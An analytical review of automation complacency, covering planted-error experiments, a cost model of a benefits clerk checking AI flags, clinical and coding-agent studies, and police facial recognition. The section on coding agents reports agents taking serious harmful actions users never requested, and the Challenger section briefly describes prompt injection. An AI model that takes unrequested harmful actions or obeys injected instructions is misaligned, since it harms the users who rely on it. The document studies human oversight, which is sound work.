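People are poor judges of how carefully they check a machine's advice. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe a 2023 experiment in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but nearly half of their remaining errors were linked to its wrong advice. In interviews, the clinicians were all optimistic about their performance with the AI and denied that it had misled them. Researchers therefore prefer to watch what people do. They give participants an automated system, make it fail on purpose, and record who notices.

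### Planting errors and seeing who notices

Researchers plant errors in an AI tool's output so that they know exactly when it was wrong, which people in a real office seldom know. The simplest measure is the *detection rate*, the share of planted errors that people catch. Automation bias produces errors of *commission* when people follow a wrong flag, and errors of *omission* when they miss a problem the tool did not flag. A low detection rate doesn't show why people missed the errors. They may not have looked, or they may have looked without knowing enough to recognize the errors.

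Some researchers therefore measure the checking itself, by timing it or by logging what people open. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, and counted how many of those readings each participant looked at. Participants looked at too few, and those who checked least thoroughly were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Checking time is easier to record but harder to interpret. If a clerk once spent ten minutes on a file and spends two by her third year, she may be checking less carefully, or she may have become faster at the same checks.

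Much of the early work concerned aircraft. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants steered a simulated plane and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines and sometimes failed to correct a fault. Participants caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. This difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

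Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, as they would for a benefits clerk with a target of forty files a day. They also concluded that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not fix it.

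The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone who looks at a reliable gauge every ten minutes may be checking it often enough and still miss a failure in minute five. A researcher needs a standard for how much checking is enough before concluding that people check too little.

### When it pays to stop checking

Suppose that checking a flagged file in the benefits office costs £30 in clerk's time and always reveals whether the flag is right. An uncaught wrong flag costs £2,000 in rent arrears, appeals and emergency housing. If the tool is wrong with probability *p*, a check saves £2,000 × *p* on average, which is more than £30 when *p* is above 1.5%.

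The clerk doesn't know *p*. Suppose she starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). If she then checks *n* flags and finds them all correct, the error rate she should expect is 1/(*n* + 2). After ten correct flags, this is about 8%. After 64 it is 1.52%, so one more check is just worth the money. After 65 it is 1.49%, and another check would cost more than it could be expected to save. By then she has spent £1,950 on checks, slightly less than the cost of one missed error.

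Stopping there is a reasonable way to save effort, though a tool that makes mistakes could still pass her check by chance. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 27% chance of getting 65 flags in a row right (0.98⁶⁵), and one that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 4% chance.

Then the supplier updates the tool and the error rate rises to 5%. Each unchecked flag now costs £100 on average, more than three times the cost of a check. The clerk still estimates the error rate at 1.49%, because she no longer opens the files that would change her estimate, and nobody else in the office sees the loss. She was right to stop checking after 65 flags, but if she knows about the update and still relies on those 65, she has become complacent.

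The office could guard against this by always checking one flag in twenty, chosen at random, at an average cost of £1.50 per flag. A clerk who handles forty flags a day would check two of them, and would take ten working days on average to find her first error after the update. Thirty clerks who pooled their results would check 60 flags a day and find about three errors on the first day.

Errors may also cluster. If one flagged claimant in ten has irregular wages, and the tool is wrong about a tenth of these people and never about anyone else, its overall error rate is 1%, which is too low to justify checking every file. But checking only the files with irregular wages would save £200 for each £30 spent.

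All these calculations assume that the office bears the full £2,000 cost of a wrong flag. Suppose it bears only £200, in staff time on appeals, and the claimant loses the other £1,800. If the manager counts only the office's costs, checking saves money only while the error rate is above 15%, and the clerk should stop checking after five correct flags. After the update, each unchecked flag saves the office £30 and costs it £10 on average, a net gain of £20, while claimants lose an average of £90.

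This office checks far less than the stakes warrant, even though nobody in it has grown careless or misjudged the tool. Reminding the clerks to stay alert would therefore do little for claimants, but making the office pay compensation would change its calculation of how much checking is worthwhile. Even £2,000 may be too low, because losing £1,800 harms someone on housing support more than it harms a council. If each pound the claimant loses counts double, checking is worthwhile as long as the error rate is at least about 0.8%, and the clerk should check 125 correct flags before she stops.

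### Whether anyone will ask

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) argue that employees neglect to check AI mainly because they don't expect to answer for it. They ran six online experiments with 1,370 participants, who played employees reviewing AI-written text. In the first, participants read a clothing shop's details and approved or rejected four social media posts. Two posts were accurate, one wrongly said the shop was open 24 hours a day, and one wrongly promised free shipping on every order. The researchers told half the participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that basic verification was enough and that the posts could go out without a manager's review.

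In all six experiments, participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. In the first, each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of approving the post about opening hours by about 1.75 and the one about shipping by about 1.6. Complacency made no significant difference to decisions on the accurate posts, so complacent participants were not simply approving more of everything. The second experiment, with 160 retail workers, had similar results.

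These results are weaker evidence about causes than random assignment would normally provide, because the main analyses compared people by how accountable they said they felt, not by which instructions they received. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more, whatever instructions they get. In the first experiment, the instructions changed felt accountability by only 0.44 points on average. Even if the reported link is entirely causal, the instructions would have changed complacency by only about 0.13 points (0.44 × 0.30). In the third experiment, felt accountability differed by 2.76 points between the instruction groups, and the same calculation gives a change of about 0.8 points.

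"Complacency" may also be the wrong word here. Participants in the low-accountability group who checked lightly were doing what their instructions allowed. Le and Kunz define complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. That definition leaves out whether the error rate and the stakes made validation worthwhile, so it includes the clerk who stops checking after 65 correct flags.

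The later experiments were about working conditions. Feeling unaccountable was most strongly linked to complacency among participants who had both a complicated procedure to follow and several other urgent tasks, which fits the older finding about competing demands. Complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output only when the scenario had them working in a team rather than alone. Perhaps they assumed that a colleague would catch any mistake.

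### Doctors given wrong advice

Trials with doctors test people on cases that resemble their real work. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the real recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 28 points.

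Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect when 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each scan. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

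Both studies compared good advice with bad, and neither had a group that worked without AI. They show that doctors often fail to catch an AI's mistakes, but not that doctors would do better without it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured physicians' performance without AI and then with it. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of those 48.

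That failure rate is 35% across the decisions in which the AI could have led a physician to abandon a correct answer, but only 2.3% across all decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. It divides the 38 correct judgements that wrong advice overturned by all 560 assessments made with AI. The 7% is therefore comparable to the physicians' 2.3%, and comparing it with the 35% would make the tumour experts seem far harder to mislead.

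Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned the tumour experts' correct judgements, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The difficulty of checking may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This need not be a bias, because a more expensive check is worthwhile only if errors are more common. If a check in the benefits office cost £60 instead of £30, the error rate that justified it would double to 3%.

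These experiments all made errors unrealistically common. Half the posts in Le and Kunz's first experiment were wrong, as were half the altered cases in the Pakistani trial and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. People who see that many errors may become suspicious and check more than they would at work. Rare problems are also harder to spot. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people doing a task modelled on airport baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People could therefore catch a smaller share of errors in offices where the tool is nearly always right than they did in these experiments.

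These experiments could also be too pessimistic, because no patient suffers if a participant gets a written case wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot beforehand from other doctors' notes. However, the chatbot's assessments may mostly have matched what the doctors would have written anyway, and nobody planted errors to see whether doctors would reject them.

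### Less effort, and what longer use adds

People also seem to put less effort into learning when an AI is available, which could make them worse at checking it later. In an experiment from *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), people researched a topic with either Google search or an AI, then advised a friend about it from memory. Those who used the AI spent less time learning, learned less, and gave shorter and less helpful advice. Some of the time saved was presumably a real benefit, since the AI had done the searching and summarising.

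In another experiment they describe, high-school students practised a new mathematical concept. Students whose AI would solve the problems for them did better than others during practice but worse in a later test without it. Students whose AI tutored them, by probing what they knew without giving answers, did no worse in the test than students who had practised without AI. How a tool divides the work with its user may therefore matter more than whether people have the tool. A new clerk who learns to judge claims by reading the flag first may never become good enough to tell when the flag is wrong.

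Almost all these experiments lasted a single session, so they show whether people miss errors but not whether they miss more as they get used to a tool. The 1993 flight simulation tracked detection over several half-hour sessions and found complacency after 20 minutes, which suggests it can set in long before a tool becomes normal. The ten correct mammogram suggestions also gave radiologists reason to trust the system, but because every radiologist received them, the study can't show how much difference they made. By the clerk's rule, a radiologist who had confirmed all ten should still have expected about 8% of later suggestions to be wrong.

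Le and Kunz recorded their participants' prior experience with AI. This experience did not predict complacency in any of the three experiments for which they report the relationship. In one of those experiments, people with more experience were more likely to approve an email containing an error, but in another they were more willing to oversee the AI's output. These results compare different people, so they have the same weakness as survey comparisons of heavy and light users.

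*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation in which operators' behaviour emerges from associations that a network learns. The simulation reproduces several standard findings, including the decline in monitoring and the effect of varying a system's reliability. If people work in a similar way, a clerk could check less because opening files has rarely revealed a problem, without coming to see the tool as fairer or safer.

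A better experiment on familiarity would randomly assign trainee clerks to see 10, 65 or 500 correct flags before the tool's first error. If checking declined among the trainees who saw 500, that alone would not show complacency, because they would have better evidence that the tool was reliable. The researchers could then tell everyone that an update had raised the error rate to 5%. All three groups would then have the same reason to check, so if the trainees who saw 500 still checked least, habit would be a likely explanation.

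### What happens when people try to prevent it

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people using an automated aid made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people are accountable for.

In the last experiment by Le and Kunz, more complacent participants were more likely to accept the AI's errors if their employer judged them on following procedures, but not if it judged them on results. Older research on accountability generally favours judging people on how they reach decisions, because those who must defend a result may become defensive about it. Judging benefits clerks by results would also be difficult, since the office may never learn which unchecked flags were wrong. And if a manager reviews every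 file to hold the clerk to account, the office pays for a second check.

**Training that includes failures.** The Pakistani trial suggests that AI's mistakes can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of teaching about AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. Some evidence supports letting people experience failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to rare failures of the diagnostic aid during training, and these participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not enough. The experiment had only 24 people. An office that copied this training would need realistic examples of its own tool's errors, and an update to the tool could make them obsolete.

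**Planted test errors.** Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags to test screeners and keep them alert. A benefits office could do the same with false flags, as long as it removed them before any payment stopped. The clinical trials planted errors only to measure checking, so they provide little evidence on whether planting errors improves it.

Too many planted errors could also waste money. If the tool is wrong in one case in 200, leaving a flag unchecked costs £10 on average, which is less than the £30 cost of checking it. If the manager adds one false flag for every fifty real ones and disciplines clerks who miss them, the clerks have good reason to open every file, and the office loses about £20 per flag. The manager would do better to put the planted errors among the files that clerks already check at random, and use them to estimate how many real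 errors those checks miss.

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** In a 2021 study of 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's recommendation, such as having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the recommendation did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

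Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is far from complete protection against its errors. The dermatology physicians had all committed to an answer first, and still gave up a correct one in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so they could not tell whether deciding first had lowered that rate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources alone, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. That result concerns overall performance, so it doesn't show which order made clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice. A clerk who judges every claim before looking at the flag also does all the work the tool was supposed to save, so an office could do this only for some files.

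**Explanations and sources.** In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also cited by *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Sources had mixed results for the dermatology physicians. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they did not. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians already inclined towards the wrong answer might have been more likely to think a source supported it.

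According to Janhonen and colleagues, the team that ran the 2023 experiment in which clinicians denied being misled reported fewer errors when it suppressed some of the AI's advice. This helps only if the suppressed advice would have misled people more often than it helped them, which is hard to know in advance. Another team, which studied automated readings of heart traces, recommended showing several possible diagnoses instead of one, so that the correct one was more likely to be included.

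In a simpler version from earlier automation research, the operator takes back the task at intervals. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established way to prevent complacency, and its simulation reproduces the benefit. In the benefits office, clerks could judge claims with the flag column hidden for one day a month, which would keep them in practice and let the office compare their decisions with the tool's. But if the supplier released a faulty update the day after, the comparison would miss it for nearly a month. Hiding the flag on two random files a day would take about the same work and would start to reveal the fault within days.

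## Records and case histories from AI in use

Usage logs, hospital records and court decisions can show how people check AI over months of real work, which single-session experiments can't. But researchers didn't plant the errors in this work, so they usually can't tell how many there were to catch. A log might show that a benefits clerk opened fewer flagged files each month, but not whether she missed any errors.

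### Approving each step or stepping in

The largest records come from coding agents, AI systems that can write software, edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

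Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop vetting each of the agent's actions in advance and instead let it work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interrupting is only a rough sign of scrutiny. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering.

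Interruptions could rise while people intervene less overall. Anthropic later reported that users refuse about 3% of the agent's requests for permission. If a turn contains five requests and a user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, she will refuse at least one in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14). Automatic approval removes all those refusals. If the log doesn't count refusals as interruptions, four extra interruptions per hundred turns would not make up for the refusals lost.

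The most experienced users were also unusually active. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have been keen to automate their work from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse 3% of requests, and argues that the 97% approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Better evidence comes from a test Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

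Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. People therefore seem to concentrate their scrutiny on plans. Reviewing plans is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but it won't catch a command that deletes the wrong files while carrying out a harmless-looking plan.

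Checking the finished code would not necessarily catch that either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the result gives little support to the hope that knowing the risks will keep people careful.

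In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default for many customers, with a classifier that approves most actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. Human approvals would fall sharply between the July and September logs even if no user's attitude had changed. The change doesn't necessarily make the tool less safe. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the company had a product to promote. Still, if people were catching few dangerous commands, replacing their approval with a better check loses little protection.

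Outsiders find it hard to test such findings. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups studied its usage data. One group, at Stanford University, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. But the researchers could not read the conversations. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each one and saw only the totals, so a badly worded question could produce a misleading result that nobody would notice.

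### Reviewers who approved more and commented less

Public software projects keep a more open record. When someone proposes a code change, another person can approve it, ask for revisions or comment on particular lines. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents between January and July 2025.

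Approvals of the agents' code rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents were not submitting smaller changes either.

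Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have inspected their code as thoroughly as before. That doesn't follow, because a reviewer with good evidence that an agent rarely makes mistakes has a reason to check less, like the clerk who stops opening files after 65 correct flags. A reviewer who checks just as carefully but finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments. The strong link between approving more and commenting less is partly to be expected, since people who approve a change usually have less to complain about.

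*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found no steady decline in the quality of their comments. The comments remained about as varied, technical and likely to ask for something specific as before, and their average length barely changed (17.6 words at first and 17.5 at the end). Reviewers who were reviewing only as a formality might be expected to write vaguer comments, though they might also have left no comments at all.

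It is not known whether the agents' code improved. Researchers could find out by checking what share of approved changes later caused faults or had to be undone. If that share stayed level while approvals rose, the reviewers were probably right to approve more.

A small group of people may also account for much of the drop in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific contributors. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Among projects active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%, so part of the decline came from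 newer projects that reviewed less from the start.

### Guilt that outlasted a year of use

Logs don't record how people feel about what they are doing. In *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg*, Aal, Aal and colleagues (2025) examined about a year of their own AI use in academic work. They report moving from guilt and reluctance to a sense of empowerment as they gained skill and became more open about using the tools.

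First-person accounts by three of the researchers are less tidy. The keenest user calls the benefits undeniable but still feels guilty about speeding through work that others do by hand. Another asked ChatGPT to draft a formal response to three conference talks, made minor edits and delivered it to great praise, but felt guilty because she hadn't told anyone she had used it. The third, a native Belarusian speaker, feels that he neglects part of himself when AI polishes his writing, and now uses it selectively.

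These accounts are more consistent with a practice becoming routine than with people losing their qualms about it. They also show that discomfort does not always come with scrutiny. The researcher who felt guilty about the conference response delivered it anyway, and she was troubled by the concealment, not by any error in the text. She also recalls that people once argued over DeepL, a translation program that academics now use openly. It is hard to say whether they settled that argument or dropped it.

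Three people's recollections can't show how common any of this is. The researchers wrote about their early feelings in hindsight, which may have made the story neater. They also used ChatGPT to rephrase the accounts and DeepL to translate them from German, so some of the calm tone may come from the software. Dated diary entries from the first week and the last would have been better evidence.

### When the AI is switched off

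People may also become less able to check an AI because they have practised less without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres switched the AI off on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they began using it.

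Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The later period covered only about three months.

The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, nearly twice as many as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for referral was unknown in more than a third of cases. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to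 normal after an unusually good spell.

A further reason for doubt is that detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the same doctors achieved before they had any AI. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, using AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If it helped as much in Poland, something else must have lowered the aided figure, and a change in patients is an obvious candidate. The doctors might also have grown lazy and searched less carefully with the AI on. The records don't include how long they spent looking, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

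The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, staying at about six per hundred patients in both periods. The numbers are too small to rule out harm, but there is no sign that doctors had begun missing more of these growths.

The study also does not show that doctors stopped checking the AI, because it measured what they found without it. A fairer test of whether AI weakens their skill would introduce it at some centres and delay it at others over the same months, then compare how well doctors at both detect without it.

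### Counting invented citations

In court, an unchecked AI error can become a public record. Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, and the lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such errors. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. A separate British list, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

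The running total can only go up, so the pace of additions is more informative. The database grew by about 2.8 cases a day between June and December 2025 and by about five a day from then to October 2026, an increase of roughly three-quarters. If the number of filings prepared with AI doubled over the same period, the error rate per filing fell by about an eighth, but if the number of filings stayed the same, the rate rose by three-quarters. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count can't be used to tell whether the error rate rose or fell.

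The database also covers only what courts notice and write about. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. An opponent may miss an invented case, or a lawyer may withdraw it before a judge comments. The count could therefore rise because judges and opponents are more vigilant, even if filers check their citations as carefully as before. eDiscovery Today doubts this explanation and asks why better detection hasn't turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opponents mostly read current filings, and few people search closed cases for fakes.

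A rising error rate wouldn't show that familiarity had made lawyers careless, because newcomers make these errors too. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made AI-generated fake citations famous, the lawyer responsible said he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before. Many later cases involve people representing themselves, who may be just as new to it. A researcher testing for habituation would need to know how long each person had used AI and how many sound filings they had produced with it.

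Each case shows that somebody submitted an invented legal authority to a court without checking it properly, though looking up a citation usually takes minutes. Two thousand examples are enough to show that professional duties don't reliably prevent this, and to justify precautions that take little effort. They don't show whether the average lawyer is checking less than last year.

### The Challenger comparison

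A group can also grow used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known about damage to the seals for years.

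Vaughan found the same sequence again and again in the records:

1. Engineers saw a sign of danger. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded a seal, which the design had not allowed for.
2. They officially recognised that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They investigated, and found reasons to think that the seal would still hold or that the backup would.
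4. They officially accepted the risk, so damage that had been an anomaly now counted as expected.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely.

The next time the engineers found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this *the normalisation of deviance*. She didn't mean that people knowingly broke rules. The engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and only outsiders who measured the damage against the original design clearly saw the deviance. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's management reversed the recommendation.

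The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argued that companies increasingly treat language model output as dependable although they know it is not, and take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. His main concern was *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar argument about people who run coding agents without approving their actions, and warned that the habit could lead to a disaster like Challenger.

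The comparison is strongest on the danger of inferring safety from past success. Before Challenger, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. By the clerk's rule, someone who knew only that should have expected about a 4% chance (1/26) of disaster on the next flight, which is a high risk for a crew of seven. Developers who have run an agent unsupervised for a month without trouble may have even less evidence of safety, because the main threat is an attacker who chooses when to strike and may not have tried yet.

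The shuttle accident also shows why counting only failures can mislead. Before the launch, people debating the temperature looked mainly at flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission that investigated the accident also included the undamaged flights. Seals were damaged on all four flights with joints at 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. Estimating the rate of invented citations likewise requires counting the filings without them.

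Other parts of the comparison are only analogies. NASA's engineers recovered the boosters after each flight, measured the damage and argued about it in formal reviews. A clerk who stops opening flagged files sees no damage, so her habit is closer to ordinary complacency. A developer who switches off approvals against company policy is breaking a rule, which the engineers Vaughan studied mostly did not do. A company may also relax human checks for good reason. Anthropic's move to automated approval resembles the fourth step on the list, but the company first measured how much the human approvals were catching.

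Vaughan's account also risks hindsight, because she started from a disaster and worked backwards. Organisations accept small anomalies all the time, and usually nothing terrible follows. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after it had come to accept strikes from falling foam. That shows her sequence wasn't a one-off, but not how often it ends badly. For an AI tool, the useful check is whether anyone wrote down in advance what result would make them stop using it, and whether they stopped when they got that result.

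### Police facial recognition in Britain

British police have used live facial recognition long enough to show how a contested tool fares outside a single workplace. The cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alert officers to possible matches. In an early deployment at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials and could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct.

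Campaigners objected to the errors, to possible racial bias and to scanning crowds at all. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that its use of the cameras had been unlawful. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. The court accepted that the intrusion on Bridges himself had been proportionate, and it did not object to the technology as such.

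Both forces later had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test their software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at the settings the police used. At a more permissive setting, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The cameras' fairness therefore depends partly on a setting that the police choose and passers-by cannot see.

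Use then grew quickly, with police in England and Wales deploying the cameras at least 256 times in 2024, up from 63 the year before. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts, of which it counted ten, or about 0.5%, as false. In Cardiff, about 93% of alerts had been wrong. The forces, watchlists and software differed, but a change that large is hard to explain by differences in how errors were counted. People who objected mainly to inaccuracy had good reason to object less strongly.

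Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. If 40% of the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time. But nobody records the ethnicity of everyone scanned, so the actual share is unknown. The figures also leave out wanted people the cameras failed to recognise.

The mistakes an accurate system still makes can be harder to correct, because officers have good reason to believe it. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black man who works to keep young people away from knife crime. He says officers held him for at least 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identification. One case can't show how officers usually behave, but an officer's check is supposed to catch this kind of mistake.

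Scrutiny from outside the police continued as the cameras became common. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy, and the High Court heard their case in January 2026. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, had intervened to argue that the policy was unlawful. By then, much of the argument was about where police may use the cameras and whom they may look for, questions that better software can't settle.

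Opinion among the wider public is harder to track. In a 2019 survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 55% of British adults wanted the government to restrict police use of facial recognition. In 2025 the Metropolitan Police cited a survey in which more than eight in ten Londoners supported its use. Someone could easily hold both views, wanting the police to find violent criminals but with limits on how they do it, so the surveys may not show the large shift towards acceptance that they appear to.

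The government has also sought to expand police use of facial recognition while considering limits on it. In December 2025, more than eight years after the Cardiff final, it began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for the technology. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, it announced plans to increase the number of police vans carrying the cameras from ten to 50.

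## Mittelstadt's argument that principles alone are not enough

The last of the four claims about the benefits office was that an organisation's published ethical principles do not make up for the checking that is lost when staff and the public stop questioning an AI tool. Mittelstadt (2019) gave the best-known argument for this in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, although the paper is mainly about the people who build AI rather than the people who get used to it.

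By 2019, at least 84 initiatives by governments, companies and other organisations had published principles for AI. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) report in *From What to How* that more than half of the 84 documents in one review covered transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They called this consensus fragile because the documents used slightly different terms and no law stopped a company from swapping one set of principles for another.

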